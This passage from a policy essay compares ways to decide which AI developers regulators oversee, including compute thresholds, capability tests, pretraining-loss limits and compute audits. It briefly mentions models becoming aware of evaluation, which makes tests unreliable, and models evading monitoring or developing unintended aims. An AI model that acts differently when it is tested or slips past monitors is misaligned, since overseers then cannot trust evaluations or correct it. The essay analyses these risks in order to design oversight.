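A test of what a model can do measures the result of know-how, so it doesn't matter whether an ability came from better data, better reinforcement learning or a talented team. It is also the only one of these triggers that could catch an old but dangerous ability in a small company's model.

The test has to come after training, however, and by then some of the risk already exists. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, so once a dangerous model exists, nobody can easily verify that its developer has deleted every copy. A compute threshold can apply before training starts, so a regulator needs something like it even if the final decision depends on tests.

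Someone also has to decide which models to test. Suppose a basic screening costs $50,000. That would add 0.7% to the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, which is about $7 million. It would add 7% at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 70% at 10²³ FLOP. Sacks's worry about small developers therefore applies more to a requirement to test every model than to Anthropic's proposal. A public body could pay for screening below some level of compute, or test only models that many people use.

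Most of the institutions needed to do this don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework describes preemption (federal law overriding state law) in far more detail than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the bodies that would assess models. Legislators can quickly write "dangerous capability" into a law, but officials can't enforce it until there is an agreed test and people trained to run it.

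### Limits on pretraining loss

The options so far are ways to choose whom to oversee. Some people in the industry now want to limit how fast models improve, and have looked for a number to base the limit on.

In his essay of 22 November, Pachocki proposes that developers commit to "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He expects models to become more aware of being evaluated at about the same time, which would make capability tests less reliable.

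Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki gives neither a level nor a date for the first limit. There may be little time to choose them. OpenAI's loss was about 0.76 in November 2026. It would reach 0.70 in about five months at the rate METR found for 2026, or in about 18 months at the average rate since GPT-4.

Loss appeals to someone worried about know-how because it improves when a developer finds better methods or data, even if training compute stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz calls loss much better than compute alone.

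Comparing companies by loss per token can be misleading. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out Kaplan's three deeper objections. The first is that loss doesn't measure progress from reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The second is that a developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stays just as strong. The third is that companies would shift their effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks models are more likely to develop aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands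 of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The third objection matters most for policy because it implies that a loss limit could make models more dangerous even if every company obeyed it. It is also the least certain, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to expand reinforcement learning, and the limit might make them expand it only slightly more than they would anyway.

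Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine them with Amodei's proposal that a company wait for a time after training a new model before using it internally to develop stronger ones. These measures fill the gap that reinforcement learning leaves. But a limit based on overall capability would need a public index, since outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's own.

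In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) are more favourable to a loss limit, which they think would be good but worse than other ways of slowing AI development. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants such a slowdown. To illustrate how a loss limit could be gamed, they describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z.

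Auditors would easily notice that trick. To find subtler ones, Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the pretraining code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, a developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once for ordinary technical reasons, which could lower its score on the standard test.

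Larsen and colleagues worry more about know-how that builds up while nobody is allowed to use it. Suppose a limit holds for 18 months, and researchers keep improving pretraining methods 3-fold a year. When the limit ends, the same chips can train a model with about five times as much effective compute as before, or about 32 times as much if methods improve 10-fold a year. A company could make that jump at once if it broke the agreement, and a rival could make it sooner by stealing the methods. They note that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem in some form, since a company that moves chips away from research can also move them back.

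They still favour the limit, partly because a delay has value even if companies later make up some of the lost progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. On balance, loss is worth collecting as one number among several, but it would make a bad sole trigger because the companies it affects most could comply by moving their progress to a stage that loss doesn't measure.

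### Reporting efficiency and AI's share of research

A developer could report its yearly efficiency gain, at both the old training size and the new one, without disclosing its methods. It should also report compute for each stage of training. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, and a regulator who still sees only the total can't tell how much that share has changed.

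Lawmakers could also apply the threshold to effective compute, which is a model's FLOP multiplied by its efficiency relative to a fixed public method. This would catch the developers that a raw FLOP count misses. But developers would have a strong reason to understate their efficiency if it determined their legal duties, whereas they have little reason to do so while it is only a statistic. Reported efficiency is therefore more useful for updating a threshold than for deciding which developers are above it.

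Anthropic proposes that developers also report how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The first figure is hard to interpret because research speed doesn't rise in proportion to it. Suppose people's time is the only limit on research and AI does its share instantly. If that share is 26%, as Anthropic estimated for August 2026, research goes 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 50% it goes twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. An error in the share too small to matter now could therefore matter a great deal once the share is high. Experiments also need chips, so the real speed-up would be smaller. A regulator should ask for an estimate of the speed-up as well as the share.

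Compute is easier to check than shares of work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could account for every hour its chips run:

1. The company logs each job, with its owner, the type of chip, the time and pointers to the code and data.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they could make models more capable.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
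4. An outside auditor checks the logs against the published totals.

In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable, and an agreement to slow down cuts this to 20%. Under Greenblatt's equation, which gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, progress would then run at about 58% of its former speed, or (20/66)^0.45, if the researchers did as much work as before. This is only a rough illustration, because AI systems do part of that work and their compute would shrink too.

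The weak points are compute that never enters the logs and the boundary between the categories. A company could pay a partner to run an experiment, or call it safety research. Dean and Larsen say their basic scheme would not hold up against companies determined to cheat, though they think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%.

### Limiting the research itself

If better methods keep lowering the compute a dangerous model needs, the most direct response is to stop people from developing them. Barnett describes an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold, requires monitoring of large groups of chips, and restricts research on general capabilities and on training across many small sites. He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. He considers further algorithmic progress almost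 impossible to reverse.

Inspectors would find this far harder to verify than a cap on chips. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and a government that won't let inspectors into its military data centres is unlikely to let them into secret research programmes. But few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors might notice if a secret programme recruited them. That advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research.

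Barnett's own study of past discoveries makes the problem look worse, since about half of the improvements would have fitted within a limit of eight H100s or the training compute of GPT-2. A government would have to restrict much harmless academic work to be confident of stopping such projects. Larsen and colleagues would limit only research that improves pretraining, which reduces the burden, but someone would still have to read research code and decide what it is for. Research limits make sense as part of an agreement to slow AI down, but they are disproportionate for a law meant mainly to identify which companies to supervise.

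### Who should see the know-how

Reports about know-how can spread it. If the law required a company to write down its unwritten methods, a thief could copy the resulting file in seconds. A regulator that collected such files from every leading developer would be a more attractive target than any single company.

So the regulator should ask for as little of the method as it can and leave the rest where it is:

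| Information | Who sees it | In what form | What a leak would give a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by purpose | The public | Rounded shares | A rough idea of the company's priorities |
| Training compute, loss and efficiency gains | The regulator | A few numbers for each model | How far ahead the company is, but not how it got there |
| Job logs, training code and lists of data | An auditor | Reading access on the company's premises, with only the findings leaving | The methods, if the auditor copied them |
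| The judgement of research staff | Evaluators who work inside the company | Conversation and observation | Some of the skill, if an evaluator later joined the rival |

Publishing even the second row has a commercial cost, as Pachocki concedes about OpenAI's losses. Confidential reporting would avoid most of that cost, but then outsiders couldn't check the regulator's conclusions. METR's report on Anthropic is a compromise, with a redacted public version. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who has not seen the full text but suspects it contains Anthropic's loss figures.

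Dean and Larsen propose a disclosure that outsiders could check. A company would describe about 30 projects, chosen at random from those it says do *not* make models more capable. If the company has classified its projects honestly, the descriptions should contain few valuable secrets. If it hasn't, outside researchers might recognise some of the projects as capability work.

For a loss test, the text has to stay hidden from developers, who could otherwise train on it, and the model has to stay hidden from everyone else. An auditor could bring the text to the company, run the model there and take away only the loss. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for these tests.

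Evaluators who work inside the company can learn things that no document contains. For example, they could see whether its researchers rely on AI as much as its figures suggest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes evaluators with employee-like access among its five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI-driven self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators and plans to bring them in from several organisations.

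Evaluators who work inside a leading AI company are also the most likely route for tacit skill to leave it. In a year there, an evaluator could pick up skill much as visitors did at laboratories with a working TEA laser. A government could forbid evaluators to join a competitor for a year or two afterwards, and assign different people to different companies. Both rules would make it harder to recruit good evaluators, because other developers want to hire the people best able to judge a training method.

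### One developer under each option

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that matches the best in the world. The company's methods give it a compute multiplier of 4, so a typical rival would need 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the model. The company earns $3 billion a year from AI and spends $2 billion on AI research. It has never trained a larger model.

| Option | Would it cover this developer? |
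|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the three states and the draft federal law | No. Revenue matters only after a model crosses the threshold |
| The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes. The company can't argue that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes. The model and the company both qualify |
| A moving line at a tenth of the largest training run | No, if the largest run takes 10²⁷ FLOP |
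| A moving line based on frontier ability | Yes |
| Revenue or research spending alone | Yes, including its unreleased models |
| Tested capability | Yes, but only after training |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Only if the efficiency comes from pretraining |
| Threshold on effective compute | Yes, at 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the company reports its efficiency honestly |
| Reports on efficiency or AI's share of research | Only if another rule already covers the company |
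| Limit on algorithmic research | It would restrict the company's next methods but not this model |

The loss limit gives the least predictable result. If the limit is 0.75 and better data and model design have brought the company's loss down to 0.74, the company has to stop. If its advantage comes from reinforcement learning instead, its loss might be 0.80, and it can continue with an equally capable model.

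If a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending trained the same model, Anthropic's proposal and any similar test of company size would no longer cover it. The EU's threshold still would, as would a capability test or a threshold on effective compute.

A state whose threshold is now 10²⁶ FLOP should probably begin by covering any developer that passes the revenue or research-spending test and trains models above 10²⁵ FLOP. This rule would rely on figures that companies already have and would immediately cover the first company. The state would next screen smaller developers' models for a short list of dangerous abilities, starting at perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, where a $50,000 test adds 7% to the cost of training. Screening would cover the start-up without giving it every duty of a large laboratory. The state could then use efficiency reports from the large developers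 to judge how quickly the screening line has to move.

The screening threshold may soon have to be lowered. The illustrative model behind the computer worm took 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so screening from 10²⁴ FLOP would include it. If the compute needed for that ability falls 10-fold a year, a new model could have the same ability and fall below the threshold after about nine months.
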